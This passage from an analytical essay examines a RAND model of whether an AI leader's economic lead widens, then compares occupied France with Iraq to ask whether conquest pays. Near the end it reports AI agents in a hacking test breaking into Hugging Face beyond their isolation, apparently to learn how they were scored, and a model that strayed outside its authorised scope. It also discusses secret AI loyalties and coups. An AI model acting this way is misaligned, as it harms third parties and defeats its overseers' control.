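If λx is −0.14 and nothing else affects the technology gap, the gap halves in about five years. The β term uses the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps, because developers learn only from AI they have the hardware to run.

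### When the lead feeds on itself

To see when a lead lasts, suppose the head starts have ended, hardware is plentiful, and both λx and λz are negative. Copying then reduces the technology gap by |λx|x a year, and learning from deployment adds βz. The technology gap grows if βz is larger, which means that z/x must exceed |λx|/β. By the same reasoning, the deployment gap grows only if z/x is less than ρ/|λz|. Both gaps can grow together only if some value of z/x satisfies both conditions, which requires

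**βρ > λxλz**

Here the product βρ measures how strongly technology and deployment reinforce each other, and λxλz measures how quickly followers close the two gaps.

If both λx and λz are −0.2, the threshold is 0.04. Suppose the leader starts about 10 percent ahead in both technology and deployment, which makes it 22 percent richer. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is below the threshold, so the gaps close. After seven years the leader is about 10 percent richer.

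With β and ρ both at 0.9, their product is 0.81 and the gaps widen. The ratio of the two incomes squares every year. The leader is 1.2 times as rich at the start, 1.5 times after one year, 2.2 times after two, 5 times after three and 24 times after four. The ratio passes 100 halfway through the fifth year.

Hardware would probably run short long before that. Once it does, deployment can grow only as fast as the leader adds chips and data centres. Sytsma shows that this need not save the follower. The richer leader can spend more on hardware, run more AI, learn from it, improve its technology and become richer again. If investment responds quickly, this hardware-reinvestment loop widens the gap when

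**βμ > λx(λh + μ)**

With λx and λh at −0.2 and β at 0.9, the loop requires μ to exceed about 0.036. Sytsma chose the range for μ to match extra AI infrastructure spending of 0.3 to 10 percent of a country's output, so this threshold corresponds to about 3.6 percent of output. The low end of the range, 0.3 percent, is close to what the world now spends on cloud infrastructure. With β at only 0.1, μ would have to exceed 0.13, which is above his range. The loop therefore requires both heavy spending and a lot of learning from use.

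If λx is positive, the technology gap grows even if deployment and hardware contribute nothing. This is the model's version of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research. Even a very small positive value counts as divergence.

### What the 4,000 simulations show

Nobody knows the true values of most of these terms, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values picked at random from the ranges above. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half of the runs and slowly in the other half. RAND's percentages for each group work out as follows.

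| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The gap tends to close | 844 | 21% |
| The gap tends to widen but stays below a hundredfold for 20 years | 1,132 | 28% |
| The gap reaches a hundredfold within 20 years | 2,024 | 51% |

A hundredfold gap would be four times as large as today's gap between Britain and Mali, which took two centuries to form. In the middle group, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years, so many runs that count as diverging would look like an ordinary lead.

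λx was positive in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap. Of the rest, the hardware-reinvestment loop drove 80, and learning from deployment without a hardware shortage drove only two. According to Sytsma's summary for RAND, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years when λx was positive and 14.5 years when it was not.

The range for λx explains most of this result. Sytsma picked values between −0.30 and 0.50 with equal probability, and five eighths of that range is above zero, so about 2,500 runs must have had a positive λx. Of these, 78 percent reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 did, or about 5 percent. If the range had ended at 0.10, only about 1,000 runs would have had a positive λx. At the same rates, around 940 runs would have reached a hundredfold gap instead of 2,024, and probably fewer, because small positive values widen the gap slowly.

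The other ranges also affect the results. Sytsma found no evidence for the values of β and ρ, so he allowed anything from 0 to 1. With λx and λz at −0.2, about 83 percent of random pairs would have a product above the threshold of 0.04. The longest and strongest head starts are also extreme. Over two years, they would give the leader a sevenfold advantage in both technology and deployment, making it about 55 times as rich even without feedback.

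Sytsma says his results describe how the system behaves and are not forecasts. The 51 percent reflects the ranges he chose, so it does not estimate the probability that an AI leader will dominate. The comparison between 78 and 5 percent is more useful because it suggests that extreme dominance depends mostly on whether AI research accelerates itself faster than followers can copy the results.

### A quarter of the speed-up

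The top of the range for λx comes from a short calculation. The amount of computing power needed for a given AI capability halves about every six months, which is equivalent to software progress of about 1.4 a year on the logarithmic scale. Sytsma supposes that automating AI research makes this progress four times as fast, which adds 3 × 1.4, or 4.2. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy's technology and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up survives copying and diffusion:

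**0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53**

He rounds this down to 0.5. Studies of past AI progress partly support the half, attributing roughly 40 to 60 percent of improvements to better algorithms. RAND gives no comparable evidence for the quarter. If only a twentieth of the speed-up survived, the result would be about 0.1, and if nothing survived it would be zero. We therefore can't use the model to determine whether diffusion would erase an AI leader's advantage, because the top of its most important range assumes a quarter would remain.

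The calculation also seems to confuse the speed at which the technology gap widens with λx, which the model multiplies by the existing gap. It gives the speed as about 0.5 a year, but setting λx to 0.5 makes a small gap widen slowly and a large one very fast. From a starting gap of 0.1, a steady 0.5 a year would bring the gap to 2.6 after five years, compared with only 1.2 in the model. After 20 years, the gap would be about 10 at the steady rate and more than 2,000 in the model, a number with no economic meaning. Correcting this would make the gap widen faster at first, when a follower might still respond, and much more slowly later.

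### Can the follower still respond?

Sytsma also tested sets of policies that the follower adopts once the leader is five times as rich per person. One, which he calls full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to computing power and supplies, which slows both its research and its expansion. Another, ecosystem containment, uses standards, purchasing rules and limits on market access to keep the leader's AI out of other countries. The table gives the percentage of hundredfold gaps that each set prevented within 20 years.

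| Policy | Strength | λx positive | λx not positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Strong denial usually prevented a hundredfold gap when the lead depended on hardware and investment. It seldom did so when advances in technology sped up further advances, and where it failed, it delayed the gap by only 1.3 years on average. Starting earlier helped, but even then strong denial prevented the gap in only about a quarter of these cases.

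That failure is partly due to the small size of the policies Sytsma tested. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06. If λx starts anywhere between 0 and 0.50, that is enough to bring it to zero or below in only 12 percent of cases, about the same as the success rate. A policy that reduced λx by 0.2 would presumably do much better, though nobody knows what such a policy would be. The results in the last column are less certain because they come from only about 80 runs.

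The finding that early action works better resembles the old argument for preventive war. RAND warns against using the results to justify aggressive policies, and the model doesn't include force or retaliation. A government that acted early would often do so unnecessarily, because in about half of the simulations the gap tended to close or stayed below a hundredfold without intervention. A follower would also struggle to restrict the leader's hardware if the leader and its allies made most of the world's chips.

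### What the model leaves out

In Sytsma's equations, followers copy at the same proportional rate however far behind they are. He notes that if catch-up strengthened as the gap grew, fewer leads would widen, and those that did would level off at a very large but finite gap. But the limit might not be very large. Suppose a gap starts growing at 20 percent a year on the logarithmic scale, and the rate falls by 10 percentage points for each unit of the gap. The gap then stops at 2, which makes the leader about seven times as rich. If the rate falls by only 5 points, the gap stops at 4, which makes the leader about 55 times as rich.

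The historical evidence on the strength of this effect is mixed. Japan and China caught up quickly from far behind, while the gap between Western countries and most others widened for two centuries. China is the most likely follower in AI and has one of the best records of catching up, so a model in which catch-up never strengthens probably makes China's position look worse than it is.

The model also leaves out trade in AI, which is central to Davidson's argument. If German factories use American AI, Germany's deployment rises and the income gap narrows. But the American developer may learn from how the factories use its AI, so its technology could improve as if they were in America. Trade could therefore make followers richer while leaving them further behind in technology, and Sytsma's single deployment gap cannot represent both effects.

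Sytsma assumes that AI can do any work a person can, although an appendix shows that gaps can still widen if people remain useful. He also assumes that AI stays under its owners' control. His model has only two blocs, with no alliances and no third countries that could sell to both sides.

His gap is in income per person, whereas Davidson compares total output. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so if Americans were 100 times as rich per person, the American economy would be only about 25 times as large. The follower can also get richer while the gap widens. If two countries started equally rich and one's income grew 1,000-fold while the other's grew tenfold, the first would end up 100 times as rich as the second. People in the second country would be far better off than before, but their government might still fear what the first could do with its wealth.

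## Ruling what has been won: occupied France, Iraq and an automated state

A country that used AI to pull far ahead might be able to defeat its rivals, but victory brings in money only if people in the defeated countries keep working and the victor can take part of what they produce. Germany did this in France, taking more than a third of French output in 1941 and 1942. The United States spent hundreds of billions of dollars in Iraq after 2003, took no tribute and did not get the political order it wanted. AI might make conquered countries much cheaper to rule, because machines could do work that now requires people's cooperation, but the ruler would then have to depend on the machines.

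### How Germany made France pay

After the armistice of June 1940, German troops occupied much of France and left a French government, based in Vichy, in charge of the rest. Germany occupied the rest in November 1942, but Vichy ran economic policy in both zones for almost the whole occupation, subject to German approval. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) compares what France paid with what it produced.

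| Year | Payments to Germany (billion francs) | Share of French output |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 (part) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

The shares are probably somewhat too high, because the output figures leave out a large black market. But the payments leave out what the Germans seized, which was worth another 154 billion francs at 1938 prices.

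Germany demanded 400 million francs a day from France, or 146 billion a year, as occupation costs, though the occupation cost far less. The Bank of France credited the money to a German account, and the Germans used it to buy French goods. Germany also fixed the exchange rate at 20 francs to the mark, which overvalued the mark by about 50 percent. A German soldier got 20 francs for a mark worth about 13.

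Vichy raised 30 percent of the money from taxes, 36 percent by borrowing and 34 percent by creating new francs. To stop the new money from driving up prices, it rationed goods and controlled wages and prices. This left people with savings they could not spend, which Vichy steered into government bonds. French officials did most of the collecting and French taxpayers paid for the German garrison, so holding France cost Germany very little.

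Adjusted for inflation, France's wartime payments to Germany came to 111 percent of its 1939 output. France's payments to the victors of 1815 and 1871 were only a fifth to a quarter of a year's output. After the First World War, the Allies seriously expected Germany to pay about 83 percent of a year's output, and Germany defaulted after borrowing more abroad than it paid. Occhino and colleagues cite an estimate that Germany's income from all the countries it occupied in the Second World War equalled 40 percent of its domestic tax revenue. France supplied 42 percent of that occupation income.

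Most French politicians thought cooperating with Germany was in the country's long-term interest and would do less harm than violent seizure. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, Vichy gave Germany far more money and labour than the armistice required. In 1941 its leaders expected Britain to surrender soon and wanted to improve France's standing in the new Europe. Occhino and colleagues estimate that the payments to Germany were equivalent to cutting French consumption by 16 percent for twenty years, not counting the workers Germany drafted.

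### When coercion pays

In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) argues that ruthless occupiers can prevent most strikes, sabotage and fighting by the people of a modern country. Many scholars had assumed that nationalism would provoke enough of this resistance to make occupation unprofitable. Liberman's cases include the German occupations of both world wars, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe.

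Liberman argues that a modern economy gives an occupier more ways to coerce people. Farmers can feed themselves, but city workers need wages and food from shops, so an occupier can make them choose between working and starving. Good roads and communications also help the occupier find and punish resisters. *Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996) reports Liberman's estimate that an unwilling conquered country is worth about half as much economically as a committed ally.

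He counts only income from the conquered country and the cost of controlling it. He leaves out the cost of winning the war and other countries' responses, which he accepts usually make conquest unprofitable. Germany's conquests helped bring together the coalition that destroyed its government. But the resistance within France did not stop the payments, which ended only when Allied armies drove the Germans out.

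How much a conqueror should take depends on how long it expects to stay. Suppose it can take 55 percent of a country's output and shrink the economy by 10 percent a year, or take 25 percent and leave the economy the same size. At the 5 percent discount rate used earlier, the larger share is worth more if the conqueror expects to stay for less than about 25 years. An AI leader that expected its rivals to catch up soon would have a similar reason to loot, and the people it ruled would lose much more than it gained.

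### Economies that are hard to loot

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, doubts that Liberman's results apply to the richest countries today, partly because Liberman studied only countries where the occupier had enough control to try to extract something. This leaves out the countries that fought hardest. The Nazis might have found Britain much harder to exploit than France, for the same reasons that they failed to conquer it.

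Soviet rule in Eastern Europe is Liberman's only case after 1945, and his weakest. Brooks cites a RAND estimate that the Soviet empire cost up to 3 percent of Soviet national output in 1980, with nearly two thirds of that going to Eastern Europe. Liberman replies that the subsidies were smaller than what the East European countries spent on armies that helped defend the Soviet Union. Brooks doubts that those armies would have been loyal enough to be worth the money.

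He mainly argues that a conqueror can ship machines home but will get little use from them without the people who know how to run them. Researchers and engineers may flee, and those who stay are hard to supervise, because a guard cannot tell whether someone staring at a screen is solving a problem or avoiding work. Closer supervision would probably make them less inventive. Investors would also hold back money, since a conqueror cannot credibly promise not to confiscate it.

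Production that crosses borders makes the problem worse. Brooks imagines a conqueror that captures a factory making car transmissions while the engines and body panels come from other countries. The conqueror would have to build the missing parts, buy them or sell the transmissions to a foreign car maker, which would soon look for a safer supplier. Financial wealth can leave even faster. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, its forces searched the computers in Kuwait City and found that the banks had already transferred the cash abroad electronically. A conqueror of Taiwan would have similar trouble with TSMC's chip factories, which rely on experienced engineers and Dutch machines.

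Brooks gives reasons to expect lower returns but does not measure how much lower they would be. He says that none of these reasons is decisive alone and that they apply only to the most advanced economies. They also matter less to a conqueror that wants oil, ports or farmland.

### Iraq after 2003

American-led forces invaded Iraq in March 2003 and took Baghdad in about three weeks. In May the occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army and barred senior members of the ruling Baath Party from public jobs. Hundreds of thousands of men with military training lost their pay, and ministries lost many of their managers. An insurgency grew, followed by a civil war between Sunni and Shia armed groups. By the time American troops left in December 2011, nearly 4,500 of them had died, along with more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

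The war cost the United States about $800 billion over those years, or nearly $90 billion a year. Iraq's economy produced less than that annually until about 2007, so even taking a third of its output, as Germany did in France, would not have covered the war's cost. The United States did not try to take that much. Iraq's oil revenue went into a fund for Iraq's benefit, and European and Asian companies won most of the large oil contracts that Iraq auctioned in 2009.

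The United States removed Saddam Hussein, and Iraq has held regular elections since 2005. But the United States wanted a stable, friendly democracy. Iraq instead had governments with close ties to Iran, and in 2014 the Islamic State captured Mosul, one of the country's largest cities. Weisiger says a lack of military capacity was not the reason the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government in Iraq and Afghanistan.

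### Why France paid and Iraq did not

Germany mainly wanted goods and labour from France, and the existing French government could supply them. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) quotes Occhino and colleagues' judgement that the French payments were probably the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact". The United States wanted to change who governed Iraq and how, so it dismantled the organisations it would have needed to collect taxes and keep order, and an occupier that does this has to do the state's work itself.

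Liberman would add that Germany was willing to use terror, while the United States faced moral, legal and political limits. This explains part of the difference, but ruthlessness alone does not produce income. Germany treated Poland and the occupied Soviet Union far more brutally than France, yet they contributed much less per person to its war economy. They were poorer, and the Nazis were trying to destroy their societies as well as exploit them.

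A conqueror's plans for the tax system also matter. *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (Fearon, 2008) suggests that a democracy that gives people in conquered territory the same rights as its own citizens has little economic reason to conquer another democracy. If two equally rich countries merge and their people pay the same taxes and receive the same services, neither country gains from the other. A dictator, by contrast, can tax the conquered country and keep the money.

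French industry was also nearly as powerful as Germany's, whereas Iraq's economy was tiny beside America's. Germany held France for only four years, and resistance grew from 1943, when forced labour in Germany gave young Frenchmen a reason to hide and fight. The French payments therefore show what a conqueror can take in the short run from a rich country with a cooperative government, but they are weak evidence that Germany could have kept taking as much for decades.

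### What machines would change

Weisiger expects the political limits on victory to remain even if AGI makes an army much better at winning battles. He argues that no message, however well AI designs it, can persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. If people suspected that appeals to cooperate were AI propaganda, they might resist more and also stop believing honest offers.

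This is a good argument against ruling by persuasion, but it is weaker against a ruler that needs very little from the population. Even dictators today need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and either can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make this point in a summary of *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), their report on how AI could let a few people, or even one, seize power without that help.

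They describe three dangers. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obeyed only the head of state. Someone who helped build the systems could give them a secret loyalty that testers would struggle to find. A small group could keep the best AI to itself and use it to design weapons, plan strategy and break into other people's computers. They think this could happen even in an established democracy.

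Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, extends the argument from seizing power to keeping it. Rulers and the rich have always needed other people to work and fight, and he thinks this dependence helped produce public education and democratic institutions. If AI and robots took over both, a country's output and military strength would no longer depend on its population, and its elite would have less reason to share anything. He compares this to the fate of the samurai, who lost their place in Japanese society once conscripted peasants with rifles could defeat them. Carvalho calls his scenario a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

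Policing is already getting cheaper. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a sharp fall in the money and labour that mass surveillance requires. Police can feed the surveillance data into systems that try to predict who will cause trouble, so that a government can act before any protest starts.

Automation could greatly reduce the number of people an occupier needs. American military doctrine has suggested about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants to suppress an insurgency. For Iraq's population of about 25 million in 2003, that meant 500,000, almost three times the largest American force there. If machines could do nine tenths of the work, 50,000 people would be enough. Nobody has shown that they can, and much of an occupier's work, such as searching houses and guarding pipelines, would require capable robots as well as software.

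Automation would also weaken some of Brooks's reasons for thinking that conquest is no longer profitable. A conqueror with its own AI would want the country's land, minerals, power stations and factories, and would not need to stop foreign engineers from fleeing or check that they were putting in enough effort. But a country with that much automated labour would already be very rich, and could probably buy most of the minerals for less than the cost of a war. The people living on the land would be worse off than the French were, because the occupier would have no economic reason to keep them fed.

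The research on coups applies only partly to foreign conquest. Someone who seizes power at home starts with a working state, including its records and the systems its citizens already use, but an occupier has to install machines among people who may smash the cameras and cut the power lines. During the years when AI could do office work but robots were scarce, an occupier would still need many local people, and Weisiger's argument would apply almost fully.

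### The ruler's own problems

A ruler needs to know what people produce and whether officials carry out orders. The Germans never fully knew this in France, where farmers and firms hid goods and sold them on the black market. AI could search bank records, messages and camera footage for hidden output, but people would learn what it looked for and change their behaviour. Officials who feared punishment might also give it false figures.

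A ruler who replaced human officials with AI would still have trouble supervising the administration. Brooks's conqueror cannot tell what an engineer is thinking. The ruler would have the same difficulty with the AI, and might have to rely on other AI systems to check its work.

Victors also disagree about how to use what they have won. Hermann Göring promoted looting in France, and Nazi policy was then to shrink French industry, while the German Foreign Office wanted France to contribute more to the war. The dispute lasted until early 1942, when the failure to defeat the Soviet Union quickly forced Hitler to mobilise every factory he could. A coalition would also argue over who got the income and who commanded the forces.

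Automated forces could make such divisions more dangerous. Today, a general who wants to overthrow a government has to persuade thousands of soldiers. If one person could command an army of machines, whoever gained control of it could turn it on the rest of the winning side. A country could win a contest for dominance while its citizens got none of the gains. Requiring several people to approve important orders would reduce this risk, but it would bring back some of the need for agreement that automation was supposed to remove.

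The ruler also has to keep control of the AI. A reader commenting on a version of *AI-enabled coups* posted on the forum LessWrong argues that anyone who seizes power this way will have to trust the AI and cannot easily also use people to control it. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because AI agents will break the law and undermine a government that has no way to punish them, while citizens who have lost their jobs grow resentful. The point about citizens is less convincing, since a strike has little force if machines do the work.

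Two events in 2026 give some evidence about how well developers can control their AI systems. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scoring them. OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

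The Hugging Face incident suggests that a ruler could lose control of many AI systems at once. Copies of one model may all respond to a situation in the same way, so they could disobey together without having to find each other and take a shared risk, as mutinous soldiers must. The delay in finding the incident's cause also suggests that thousands of AI officials would be hard to supervise.

Neither event shows that later systems will be uncontrollable. The agents were taking a hacking test, and there is no evidence that they were seeking political power. OpenAI found the cause, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests revealed a problem. Developers may learn to prevent such behaviour, or more capable systems may become better at hiding it. A company can tolerate delaying a release, but a government that has already dismissed its human police would find it much harder to switch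 off the systems that replaced them.

### Coercion without rule

A leader that cannot profit from ruling a rival may still want to disarm it. Liberman does not count the benefit of neutralising a hostile neighbour. Destroying a rival's power stations, missiles or data centres requires no tax collectors, no garrison and no cooperation from anyone there.

Carvalho warns that leading AI companies could paralyse a country, much as a national strike would, by cutting off AI that the country depended on. Suppose AI adds 30 units a year to a country's output and the country pays 5 for it. Cutting off access would cost the supplier at most 5 a year and the country a net 25. The threat would be much weaker if the country could switch to another developer or had enough chips to run an open-weight model.

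Disarming a country without ruling it also takes continuing work, because someone has to check for weapons and enforce the limits. The Allies limited Germany's army to 100,000 men after the First World War, but they did not enforce the limit when Hitler openly rearmed in 1935. Advanced AI might make the checking easier by searching satellite images and communications for signs of hidden weapons.

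The United States treated Iraq this way for twelve years before invading. After driving Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in 1991, it left Saddam Hussein in power. United Nations inspectors destroyed most of Iraq's chemical weapons and dismantled its nuclear programme. American and British aircraft patrolled large parts of the country, and sanctions impoverished its people. These measures cost the United States far less than the later occupation, and they earned it almost nothing.

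A weaker state would therefore have little reason to feel safe just because a conqueror could not profit from ruling it. Giving up its weapons would not guarantee its safety either. Iraq no longer had stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons when the United States invaded in 2003.
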